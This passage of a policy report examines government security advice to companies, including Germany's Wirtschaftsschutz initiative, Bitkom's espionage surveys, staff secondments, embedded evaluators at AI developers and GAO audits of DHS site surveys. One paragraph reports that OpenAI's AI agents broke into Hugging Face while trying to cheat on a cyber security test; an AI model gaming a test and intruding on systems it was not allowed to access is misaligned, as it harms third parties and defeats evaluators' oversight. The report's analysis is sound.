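| Online portals | BSI | Cyber security information and a way to exchange it |
| CyberRisikoCheck | A private IT firm, following a published standard | An interview, a score and a list of improvements |

The CyberRisikoCheck comes closest to the assessments in Britain and the United States. It is mainly for companies with fewer than 50 employees. The IT firm interviews the company for one to two hours, checks 27 requirements in six areas and awards points. Its report recommends an action for each unmet requirement, puts the most urgent first, and lists public subsidies that could help pay for them. The check covers only IT security and, like Britain's Personalised Action Plan, depends on the company's own answers. In especially serious cases, the BSI sends its own staff to get a company's systems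 working again.

Associations also bring companies and officials together, and did so before the initiative existed. At the opening of an event on espionage and sabotage in February 2016, Gaffal told Bavarian business leaders that they had held such discussions ahead of the Munich Security Conference since 2006 (*Spionage, Sabotage, Kriminalität*, 2016). The BfV's president attended the event.

### The states' own intelligence offices

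Each of Germany's sixteen states has its own domestic intelligence authority, which answers to the state's government and is not a branch of the BfV. The state office is usually the natural contact for a medium-sized company. Its staff give talks at companies, advise managers confidentially, and pass on federal material. For example, Lower Saxony's office, Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen, put the new national strategy on its website. Bavaria's office has run a cyber centre since 2013 where companies can report attacks in confidence. Its analysts compare each attack with others they have seen and can warn other companies without naming the victim.

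Companies can ask these intelligence offices for advice without starting a criminal case because the offices, unlike the police, have no general duty to investigate every crime they learn of. If a manager reports a stolen design to the police, officers may copy the company's servers, and journalists may later attend the trial. Like the BfV, however, the offices have no police powers.

Having sixteen state offices also makes the system confusing. A company with factories in Bavaria, Hesse and Saxony has to deal with three state offices, three state police forces and the federal agencies. DIHK (2023) found that companies hit by an IT emergency often did not know whom to ask for help, although the initiative's website had by then been collecting the agencies' offers for seven years. The interior ministry is now considering a single national contact point.

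### What the associations add and what they cost

The strongest argument for this design is its reach. German law requires most businesses to join their regional chamber of industry and commerce, and craft businesses have their own chambers. Few companies are therefore completely outside the network, although freelance professionals such as architects usually are.

In its strategy, the Bundesregierung concedes that Wirtschaftsschutz has so far reached almost only companies with somebody responsible for security, and that a very large part of the economy has no such person. This gap matters because the government had set up the initiative ten years earlier particularly to protect small and medium-sized companies. The associations seem to have provided another source of advice to companies that were already paying attention to it. The government now plans to reach the others through social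 media, online events and AI chatbots, and to have the initiative's members introduce start-ups to similar companies that have improved their security.

The argument that the partnership builds trust is stronger, although it rests more on reasoning than on data. A manager who would hesitate to phone a spy agency can ask the chamber about an odd visitor without giving the company's name to the state. This also eases the worry that an agency may collect intelligence on the companies it advises. An association can in turn tell the agencies what its members are seeing without naming them.

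Notices that an association emails to thousands of companies have to leave out some detail. Like a public advisory, they can describe a method but cannot identify the target, so an agency has to contact that company directly.

The advice also reaches companies slowly. If the BfV, the BDI and the machine builders' association each took two working days to pass on a notice, one finished on a Monday would arrive on Tuesday of the following week. That delay hardly matters for a warning about a recruitment scheme that runs for months, but a warning about a stolen password would come far too late. The government says it will review how it sends out urgent warnings.

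### What the Bitkom survey measures

The government's strategy gives no figures for how many companies use the initiative's services or act on the advice. The government wants to build an overview with measurable indicators, but the agencies first have to agree on common definitions.

The best-known numbers come from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, which has surveyed companies about theft, espionage and sabotage since 2015. Between April and June, interviewers for its *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026) telephoned managers at 1,003 companies with at least ten employees and €1 million in annual revenue. The table compares the results with those of Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2025* (2025). The two rows marked "calculated" show Bitkom's percentages converted into shares of all companies surveyed.

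| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that they were affected in the past year | 87% | 67% |
| Suspected that they were affected | 10% | 29% |
| Estimated damage | €289.2 billion | €211 to €270.8 billion |
| Traced an attack to a foreign intelligence service, share of those certain | 28% | 37% |
| The same, share of all companies (calculated) | 24% | 25% |
| Had information from the authorities, share of those with findings about the attacker | 35% | 50% |
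| The same, share of all companies (calculated) | 29% | 33% |

Bitkom reported for 2026 that 96% of companies were affected or suspected they were. "Affected" is a broad category that includes the theft of a laptop or phone, so the figure does not mean that spies have infiltrated nearly every German company.

Bitkom also emphasised that foreign intelligence services were behind more and more attacks. The share has risen sharply since 2023, when it was only 7%. But Bitkom asks about the attackers only when a company is certain it was affected, and far fewer companies were certain in 2026. The number of companies that blamed a foreign service barely changed, from about 243 to about 248.

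The apparent improvement in help from the authorities shrinks for the same reason. It may still be real, but some companies may be certain of an attack because an agency told them about it, which would raise the share even if agencies helped no more often.

The damage figure starts with the companies' own estimates of what they lost through lawsuits, lost sales, investigations and so on. Bitkom then scales these up to all German companies of the same minimum size. According to the method note in Bitkom's *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), the lower figure of €211 billion includes only companies that were certain of an attack. For the upper figure, Bitkom adds the suspected cases that exceed the usual 10%. In 2026 that means 19 percentage points, and the published total follows if these companies lost as much on average as the certain ones:

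€211 billion × (67 + 19) ÷ 67 = €270.8 billion

This is a bold assumption about companies that do not know whether anything happened to them. By the same arithmetic, most of the fall from €289.2 billion came from fewer companies being certain that something had happened, because the estimated loss for each percentage point of such companies fell by only about 5%.

Scaling up also magnifies mistakes. If each company in the sample represents 300 companies, a manager who guesses a loss of €50 million when it was €5 million adds €13.5 billion to the national total. Some categories do change suspiciously. Losses from patent infringement fell from €16 billion to €0.9 billion in a year, while losses from fraud rose from €0.9 billion to €8.4 billion. Bitkom does not explain in its method note how it weights companies or handles extreme answers.

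Bitkom attributes 76% of the damage, at least €160.4 billion, to cyberattacks. That is roughly 3.5% of Germany's GDP, while the British government estimates that cyber breaches cost the UK about 0.5% of its GDP. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, but German companies are unlikely to be seven times as badly protected as British ones. Bitkom's members include companies that sell security products, and the BfV, whose president helped to present the 2026 results, also benefits when the threat looks large. The total is best read as a sign that losses are substantial.

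Bitkom's *Spionage, Sabotage und Datendiebstahl* (2015) found that only one in five victims had turned to a state body, usually the police, and that fear of negative consequences held others back. That was a year before the initiative began, and Bitkom's 2026 report does not give the number of victims who informed the authorities, so these reports can't show whether working through associations has made companies more willing to talk to the authorities.

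In the 2026 survey, 59% of companies that suffered damage from a cyberattack blamed poor detection, 57% wrongly configured systems and 55% weak control of accounts and access. Only 18% blamed employees' lack of security awareness. The initiative mainly raises awareness, for example through notices in chambers' newsletters, and these notices do not fix wrongly configured systems.

### From advice to legal duties

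Germany now requires some security measures that it used to only recommend. A law implementing the EU's NIS-2 directive on network security took effect in December 2025 and raised the number of organisations with cyber security duties from about 4,500 to about 29,500. They must register with the BSI and manage their cyber risks. They must also report a serious incident within 24 hours, even if they fear bad publicity, and send a fuller report within 72 hours.

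A second EU directive, on critical entities, concerns physical protection. Under the German rules that implement it, the government identifies critical infrastructure by nationwide criteria for the first time. The rules require operators to assess their risks and meet minimum resilience standards, and they set up a system for monitoring disruptions.

The BSI now both advises companies and enforces the law, and it can fine those that break it. Companies may therefore be less frank with the BSI than with the BfV and the state intelligence offices.

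The interior ministry is also considering whether to require companies above a certain size to appoint someone responsible for security, an idea that came from large companies. Every company covered by the rule would then have someone to read the associations' warnings. The ministry has not decided on the size, but it wants to exempt smaller companies, which have been the hardest for the initiative to reach.

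## Placing government security experts inside companies

The German interior ministry may require larger companies to appoint their own security officer. A government could also post one of its own experts at a company for months or years, whereas a CISA adviser stays for two days at most. The closest documented schemes have other purposes, but they give some idea of who would pay the expert and what the company could withhold.

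Officials and journalists use *embedding* for three arrangements, which differ mainly in who controls access. Company employees may work part-time in a government agency and take what they learn back to their employer. A government may lend one of its staff to a company for a fixed period with the company's consent, which is called a secondment. Or the law may give a resident official the right to work on the company's premises, even without the company's consent.

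### Company staff inside the agency

In the UK's Industry 100 scheme, private-sector employees join NCSC teams for between one day a week and one day a month. When NCSC launched the scheme in early 2017, it wanted 100 people by the end of the 2017/18 financial year, with industry paying, according to the American broadcaster VOA. In October 2025 NCSC counted 160 participants, including 43 who had joined that year. At those hours, they are equivalent to about 8 to 32 full-time staff.

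An applicant sends NCSC a form and a CV and has an informal chat with the team that might take them. They need Security Check clearance, the British vetting level for regular access to secret material. The employer keeps paying the salary, which NCSC says maintains independence, though this makes the secondee independent only of NCSC and not of the employer.

In testimony on openparliament.ca, an industry witness told Canadian members of parliament that secondees from competing companies work together at NCSC on "neutral territory". This limits the advantage to any one company, at least among companies that can spare someone to send.

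The secondees have, for example, studied risks to satellite navigation in aviation and helped NCSC share threat data. Their NCSC hosts rated more than 80% of them "valuable" or better, but the hosts had agreed to take them, and the rating measures their usefulness to NCSC, not what their employers gained. An engineer from an AI developer might return with useful contacts and a better idea of which records reveal an intruder, but could not tell uncleared colleagues the secret reasons why.

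For people who cannot give that much time, NCSC's Cyber League offers workshops and discussion groups. Members must play a prominent role in cyber security and sell related products or services to UK customers, so most AI developers would probably not qualify.

### How a secondment works

American law allows the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to exchange staff with private companies in both directions. Congress created the department's Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE) in the defence act for fiscal 2017. The table lists the terms in the Department of Defense's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025), updated with a later change explained in the Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026).

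| | Department employee at a company | Company employee at the department |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The department | The company, which may not charge the cost to a federal contract |
| Length | Three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total | The same |
| Main limit | Must not use procurement information to help the company | May not do work that only government employees should do |
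| Afterwards | Must stay in government service for twice the length of the posting | No automatic cooling-off period |

The programme is meant to develop staff and bring in new skills, and its terms do not require a seconded employee to work on the company's security. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it could probably use this law to post an engineer at an AI developer.

If the NSA places an engineer at a company for a year, all three sign a written agreement and the NSA keeps paying her. Afterward, she owes the government two more years of service. If she breaks the agreement without good reason, she must repay the cost of the posting. The company can end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, including that it dislikes her questions.

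The agreement and her hosts' choices determine what the government expert sees at the company. The information paper contains no rule on what she may report to the NSA about the company. Because the NSA also spies, a company would be wise to settle this in the written agreement, which might let her report signs of a foreign intrusion at once but require the company's consent to report anything else.

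Cooling-off rules stop people from using recent government contacts for a new employer. Until recently, an engineer who returned to a company after a posting at the department could not contact their former office on the company's behalf for one to two years. The defence act for fiscal 2026 removed that restriction for company staff on the exchange, but not for government employees who leave for a company. The department argues that the restriction had deterred top experts from taking part. That is plausible, but the restriction also kept a company from gaining an advantage over rivals that had sent nobody.

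CISA belongs to another department, so it cannot use this law. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which many agencies use to lend and borrow staff, covers universities, nonprofits and state governments but not private companies, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. Exchanges with companies can be small even where Congress has allowed them. The Department of Veterans Affairs planned to send and receive 18 to 30 people a year, according to the Partnership's *Talent Exchange Program Summaries* (2021).

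### What a resident expert can do

A visiting adviser might learn that only 30 engineers can open an AI developer's model weights, but an expert working inside the company might also be there when a team rushing to launch a product decides to copy the weights to new machines and give 200 people temporary access. The expert can object before it happens, and check a few days later whether anyone has closed the accounts. In Britain's subsidised reviews, the reviewer gets in touch again only after six months.

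A resident also learns how the systems really work. A network diagram may omit an old backup server that one engineer keeps running because an important program depends on it. Staff are more likely to mention such things to someone they see every day.

A recent investigation of an AI developer shows how much time matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber security test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit then investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator described the agents' work as "often missing key details".

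At Anthropic, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The two investigations addressed different questions and are only loosely comparable, but few outsiders could have made METR's estimate in six days.

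### What a resident costs

A resident expert who eats lunch with the engineers every day, and may want a job there later, could become reluctant to report their mistakes. The government could replace her every year or two, but each successor would have to learn the undocumented systems from scratch.

Companies also worry about losing their secrets. When Anthropic and OpenAI discussed letting outside evaluators work in their offices, they feared that the evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule would make sense for government experts placed in companies too, but the government would then need a different expert for every company.

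If the government had only enough experts for one or two companies, those companies would get free help that their competitors did not. The government could rotate its experts or share general lessons with everyone, but the host company would still have had an expert working there for a year.

Security experts are scarce. If a CISA site survey takes an adviser four days including paperwork, an adviser placed full-time in one company, working 220 days a year, could otherwise do 55 surveys. Placing three advisers at each of six AI developers would take only 18 people, but they would have to understand both how states steal secrets and how AI developers train models. The US government needs such people itself. Its Tech Force programme has hired nearly 500 private-sector engineers to secure government systems, according to IBTimes UK.

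### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised them "employee-like access". Both companies later signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside evaluation.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would do the work. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

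The main issue in negotiations with other evaluators was who would control publication. Reuters' sources said both developers were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators get less access; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does a narrower review and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

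OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements, using Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and press reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
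|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Like a risk assessment employee's, except for customer data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Within agreed limits; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

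OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety employee OpenAI had fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise". He may hold a grudge, but Transluce, which agreed to the terms, also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors may ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

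Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Even under better terms, the public may learn little. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, which came from a separate project that began before the pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

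These evaluators study the models rather than protect them from theft. Apollo is looking for signs that models work against their developers, and Transluce is examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training. A security expert would need door records, account permissions, network diagrams and staff vetting files, and would have little need for the models' answers.

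Publication, the main dispute with the evaluators, would also matter less with security experts. Their findings should stay secret at least until the company has fixed the weaknesses, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help a thief, while an evaluator's report is useful to the public. The evaluators may make theft slightly easier, because a foreign state can target their accounts and laptops too. OpenAI therefore has a good reason to screen assessors for security, although it can also use its approval to keep out a critic.

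### Inspectors whom a company cannot refuse

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks the comparison works against Anthropic because big banks get whole teams of examiners.

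American nuclear plants have resident inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal rule requires each plant's operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and an office where nobody can watch or overhear them. The inspectors must show identification and follow the plant's security and radiation procedures. If new employees need training or an escort at first, the NRC accepts the same for its inspectors.

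During consultation on the rule, one commenter suggested letting operators examine inspectors' personal histories, and another suggested limiting inspectors' access to proprietary information. The NRC rejected both. OpenAI, by contrast, approves Transluce's staff and can withhold information from Apollo to protect its own intellectual property.

The NRC can insist on placing resident inspectors in commercial reactors because nobody may run one in the United States without its licence. An AI developer needs no such licence to train a model, so it can set the terms of the government's access and end that access. A right of entry like the NRC's would also make developers somewhat less frank, because the NRC can penalise a plant for what its resident inspectors find.

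## What companies do after a government assessment

A protective security adviser can only ask an owner later what they have done about a weakness and, unlike a nuclear regulator, cannot penalise an owner who ignores it. In 2011 DHS's advisers followed up at 610 sites they had surveyed, and the owners of 126 (21%) said they had completed an improvement.

The figure comes from Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2012) covers 2,195 site surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments from October 2008 to September 2011. At that time, a survey gave the owner scores and a comparison with similar sites, but no recommendations. A vulnerability assessment took up to three days. The team, which usually included two National Guard members, suggested specific remedies, such as extra cameras or barriers against speeding vehicles.

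### Which sites the advisers reached

Each year DHS listed the facilities whose loss would do the most damage to the country, and it told its advisers to approach their owners first. To see whether this had worked, GAO compared the list with DHS's record of completed visits. GAO's software found 241 surveys (11%) that matched or might match a listed site. DHS staff then matched the records by hand, using their knowledge of the sites, and found 674 (32%). For vulnerability assessments, the software found 67 and the staff found 173.

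Most of the trouble was clerical. The two databases could list the same company as "ABC Company" and "ABC", or its address as Main Street and E. Main St. The DHS count is probably closer to the truth, since software misses matches that a person would recognise, but outsiders could not check that count. Even the DHS count fell short of 50%, the unwritten goal given by a DHS manager.

DHS had a list of 69 owners who declined the advisers' offer of a survey between March 2009 and 2011. The list did not give their reasons, so GAO asked 83 advisers what they had heard, and 80 replied.

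| Reason owners gave for declining a site survey | Advisers who heard it often or sometimes |
|---|---|
| Federal or state officials already regulate or inspect the site | 53% |
| Legal worries about how DHS would protect and share the data | 53% |
| A record of security gaps could make the owner liable after an incident | 44% |
| Company policy | 43% |
| No time or resources | 35% |
| A private firm had already assessed the site | 33% |
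| Little sense of a threat | 32% |

These are percentages of advisers, not of refusals, so they do not show how many owners had each worry. Still, two of the three most common reasons concern what might happen to the information afterwards, so the law that keeps survey data out of civil litigation had evidently not reassured everyone.

### Late results

DHS guidance gave advisers 30 days to deliver the dashboard with a site's scores. Of the 570 dashboards due in fiscal 2011, 139 (24%) arrived on time and 344 (60%) were late. Most of the rest had no recorded delivery date. Managers expected vulnerability assessment reports within 60 days. Of 206 reports, 26 met that deadline, 84% were late, and about half were more than 60 days late.

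At one site GAO visited, managers had received nothing ten months after their survey and did not know they were supposed to receive anything. An adviser still waiting for a report called the delays "a big credibility problem" with owners. DHS blamed the delays on a backlog caused partly by changes to its quality checks, on the need for the adviser and the owner to meet in person, and on advisers who entered delivery dates late or not at all.

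Late delivery also left owners less time to act before DHS checked what they had done. Advisers were supposed to follow up 180 days after the survey. Almost half of the late dashboards came at least 30 days past the deadline, so those owners had four months or less to read the results, find the money and finish the work.

DHS planned to put the dashboards online so that advisers would not have to deliver them by hand. According to the web page for GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, DHS reviewed its delivery data, set deadlines and changed its system in February 2013.

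### What the owners changed

The follow-ups took place between January and September 2011. Advisers asked about the same six areas that the survey covers.

| Answer | Sites | Share of 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed an improvement | 126 | 21% |
| Had completed one and credited the survey | 102 | 17% |
| Had improvements planned or under way | 250 | 41% |

If no site appears in both the completed and the planned groups, 234 owners (38%) had neither finished nor planned anything.

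The most common completed improvements were in information sharing, such as joining a working group, and physical security. Joining a working group takes little money or time, but information sharing makes up only about a tenth of the Protective Measures Index under Argonne's published weights. GAO also asked representatives of ten high-priority sites whether 180 days was long enough to capture improvements. Six said it would capture only the most basic ones, and the other four did not comment.

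However, the 21% includes owners who had more than six months to act. Of the 610 follow-ups, 402 concerned surveys that DHS had done more than 180 days before it introduced the questionnaire. The extra time should have raised the share with finished work. DHS had also done 522 surveys that were due for a follow-up in this period, but its advisers followed up on only 208 of them.

The true rate for the 522 owners could be well above or below 21%, because 314 of them got no follow-up. If 21% of the other 208 had improved something, the same share as in the whole group, that would be 43 sites. The rate for all 522 would then be 8% if none of the 314 had done anything, and 68% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely.

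The follow-up questions did not cover why owners had not made improvements, so it is unknown how many lacked money and how many disagreed with the findings. GAO has only individual comments on the reasons. One adviser said that some owners see great value in upgrades while others are put off by the cost. A representative of one site said that security was among management's top concerns "until budget time". DHS officials were wary of asking for more detail because they thought intrusive questions might damage their relationship with owners.

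Cost is a believable explanation, because much of the harm from an attack can fall on people other than the owner. The survey can still help a security manager argue for funding. Six of the eight high-priority sites that had received results had used them to support proposals for improvements.

DHS accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations. In June 2013 it introduced a tracking system for refusals, and it later updated its follow-up questions.

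### Later audits

From fiscal 2011 to 2013, DHS offices conducted or required thousands of assessments, some voluntary and some compulsory. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2014) compared ten of the methods they used. The methods consistently covered perimeter security but not cyber security, so DHS could not combine the results to decide which sites needed help most. DHS also could not tell whether two of its offices had assessed the same site. For example, the Coast Guard might require a port operator to do an assessment, and an adviser might then offer another. Owners complained of fatigue from repeated assessments, which fits the advisers' reports that regulated sites often declined their offers. DHS later carried out five of GAO's six recommendations.

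GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reports that nine of 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure representatives who were asked about the list of high-priority sites doubted its usefulness. The representatives named cyberattacks among their most common threats and said the list did not reflect this threat. From fiscal 2017 on, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories sent updates to the list in any one year. Even with better address matching, DHS would therefore not have known whether its advisers were reaching the right sites.

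In 2019 CISA started work on a different approach, a list of 55 functions the country depends on, such as supplying water. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not involved in it, had not heard of it or did not understand its aims. An adviser in one region objected that all 55 functions ranked equally, so the list did not help advisers decide whom to visit.

CISA did 313 site surveys in fiscal 2020, according to the same audit. The average in fiscal 2009 to 2011 was about 730 a year. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall, and CISA also did 550 of the shorter Security Assessments at First Entry in 2020. These numbers measure the advisers' activity, which is much easier to count than what owners did after the assessments.

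GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. The auditors asked 13 outside organisations about the 13 products and services CISA offered in this field. Twelve described good experiences and seven described bad ones, so at least six had both. The auditors chose these industry councils, equipment suppliers and security researchers because they were involved in the field. Their answers help identify strengths and faults, but they don't show what share of the companies CISA helps are satisfied.

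They praised CISA's training, its warnings about flaws and the skill of its incident responders. One complained that CISA often took more than a year to publish reported flaws. CISA disputed this, citing its 45-day disclosure policy, but conceded that it cannot force a supplier to fix a flaw by a set date.

Another complaint was that CISA had too few staff to review everyone's network design. Between 2019 and May 2023 it carried out 125 of the 572 reviews organisations requested (22%), although some requesters were not eligible. Demand rose after the Transportation Security Administration, which regulates pipeline security, made such reviews compulsory for certain operators and accepted CISA's free ones. CISA had four employees and five contractors for incident response in this field, and its officials said they could not handle large attacks in several places at once.

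CISA could document measuring customer service for only one of the 13, its training. Officials told GAO that they had also surveyed users of several others, but they did not provide evidence.

### Intention, action and effect

Official figures on security advice mostly cover companies' intentions and actions, not the effects. For example, if a factory owner tells an adviser that she will probably fence off her yard, that is an intention. Putting up the fence is an action, and any theft it prevents is an effect.

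DHS's published performance measures have included the share of facilities that are likely to use the results of a survey or assessment to improve their security, which is a measure of intention. DHS also collects opinions through an optional questionnaire after each assessment. People who found the visit a waste of time may not reply, and those who do reply have not yet had to seek funding for improvements. In the 2011 follow-ups, twice as many sites had improvements planned or under way as had finished any. The British pilot in which 98% of participants committed to further action also measured intentions.

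Officials' opinions also vary with their role. In GAO's 2011 poll, 89% of advisers thought the survey results moderately or very useful for reducing risk. DHS had separately asked 79 officials at the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector, of whom 29% rated the survey programme good or excellent at reducing risk and 53% said they did not know. The advisers knew the sites better but were judging their own work.

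An *implementation rate* is the share of assessed organisations, or of recommendations, for which someone made an improvement within a stated time. The 21% figure is a rate for organisations. Because the surveys came with no recommendations, any improvement counted, so an owner who joined a mailing list would count the same as one who rebuilt the perimeter.

CISA's scanning service has better data on whether organisations fix their flaws, because software checks for each flaw again instead of relying on the owner's report. CISA has told potential users that organisations typically cut their risk and exposure by 40% within the first 12 months. But some flaws would disappear without the service, because suppliers send out automatic updates. Organisations may also join when they have an unusually large number of flaws, after a scare or a change of staff, and would have fixed many of them anyway.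 CISA's study of 7,791 scanned organisations has the same weakness.

### A 60% implementation rate with a 10-point effect

In a hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 factories ask for a survey and get one. A year later, 120 of the 200 have made at least one improvement, an implementation rate of 60%.

Owners who ask for a survey are often already thinking about security, and some have set money aside. Suppose that 120 of 200 surveyed factories made an improvement within a year, but 100 would have done so without the survey. The survey then led to improvements at 20 factories, an effect of 10 percentage points.

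| Group | Improved within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Factories that asked for a survey and got one | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| The same factories if they had not got one (nobody can observe this) | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Factories that did not ask | 160 of 800 | 20% |

An agency that reports only the 60% invites readers to credit the survey with all of it. Comparing the surveyed factories with the others looks more careful, but it gives a difference of 40 points, which is still four times too large. That difference is the sum of two parts:

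(60 − 50) + (50 − 20) = 10 + 30 = 40

The 10 is the effect of the survey, and the 30 is selection bias, the gap that would exist anyway between owners who ask for a survey and owners who don't.

Asking the owners what caused the improvements does not solve the problem. In the 2011 follow-ups, 81% of those who had completed an improvement credited the survey. If 81% of the 120 owners in the example did the same, they would credit it with improvements at 97 factories, almost five times the real number. An owner who had half decided to buy cameras before the adviser came may not know whether he would have bought them anyway, and the adviser who did the survey is the one asking him.

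Selection bias can also make the service look less effective than it is. Existing regulation was among the most common reasons for declining, and regulated sites may improve because inspectors require it. If 55% of the factories that did not ask had made an improvement, the comparison would show a difference of 5 points, half of the true effect. The implementation rate can also understate the benefit, because it counts only whether a site made any improvement. An owner who would have replaced one lock anyway, but after the survey also repaired the gate and trained the guards, counts once with or without the survey.

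For these reasons, the 21% is not an estimate of what the surveys achieved. Some of the 126 owners would have acted without a visit, and a visit may have led some of the 250 with unfinished plans to complete large projects later.

### How to measure the effect

When more eligible owners ask for a service than CISA can help, some have to wait. CISA could set the order by lottery and compare the owners who go first with those still waiting. Apart from the survey itself, the two groups would differ only by chance. CISA could still serve owners of the most important sites first, outside the lottery, but the result would not apply to them.

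After a year, before the waiting group gets its surveys, an assessor who does not know which group each site is in would visit every site. The assessor would use a short checklist and ask for dated invoices, so that the study does not depend on anyone's memory. The waiting sites should get only this one visit, because an earlier one might prompt them to make changes. The analysis should keep every owner in the group the lottery chose, including those who cancelled their survey. Otherwise the least interested owners would drop out of one group and stay in the other.

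An owner who knows that an adviser is coming next year may put off buying a fence until then, which would make the survey look more effective than it is. CISA could reduce this problem by not telling waiting owners when the adviser will come.

The study would need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 50% and 60%, using the conventional statistical test, each group needs about this many sites:

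7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

That makes 770 sites, which would take roughly a year to survey at the pace of 2009 to 2011 but two and a half years at the pace of 2020. With only 200 sites in each group, a measured difference of 10 percentage points would have a margin of error of almost 10 points either way.

This design would properly measure whether companies act, but showing that fewer attacks succeed is much harder because serious attacks are rare. If 1% of unsurveyed sites suffered a serious attack each year and a survey halved that rate, the study would need about 4,700 sites in each group, by the same calculation. The two groups together would include more than three times as many sites as DHS surveyed and assessed in three years. The study would also miss any theft that the victim never noticed.

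Staged break-ins would be a practical substitute. With the owners' consent, testers would try to get into a sample of surveyed and unsurveyed sites without knowing which were which, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes before someone stops them. CISA's network testers already do something similar, though without a comparison group. Testers are not the same as a foreign intelligence service, but their attempts would at least show whether a new fence or a second proof of identity keeps anyone out.

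Britain could run a cheaper trial with its subsidised reviews, which already include a follow-up after six months. If 600 eligible companies applied for 300 grants, Innovate UK could choose recipients by lottery instead of in order of application, and contact all 600 companies six months later. A trial of that size could detect an effect of about 11 percentage points.

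## Whether guidance alone changes company behaviour

Advisers can visit only a limited number of companies, while a web page or a letter can reach every company in a country at almost no extra cost. Governments therefore publish far more advice than they deliver in person. For the advice to work, though, a company has to hear of it, read it, change something and maintain the change, and many don't complete every step. The best figures on these steps come from the UK, where the government surveys businesses every year.

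### From hearing of guidance to acting on it

The latest figures are in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research firm Ipsos questioned 2,112 randomly selected businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It left out sole traders and businesses with no IT, and asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. It weighted the answers to match British businesses by size, sector and region.

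| Share of businesses that | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for outside advice in the past year | 41% | 58% | 71% | 61% | 44% |
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% | 17% |
| Have a written cyber security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% | 36% |
| Trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 19% |
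| Reviewed the risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 15% |

The last column is close to the first because 81% of these businesses have fewer than ten staff.

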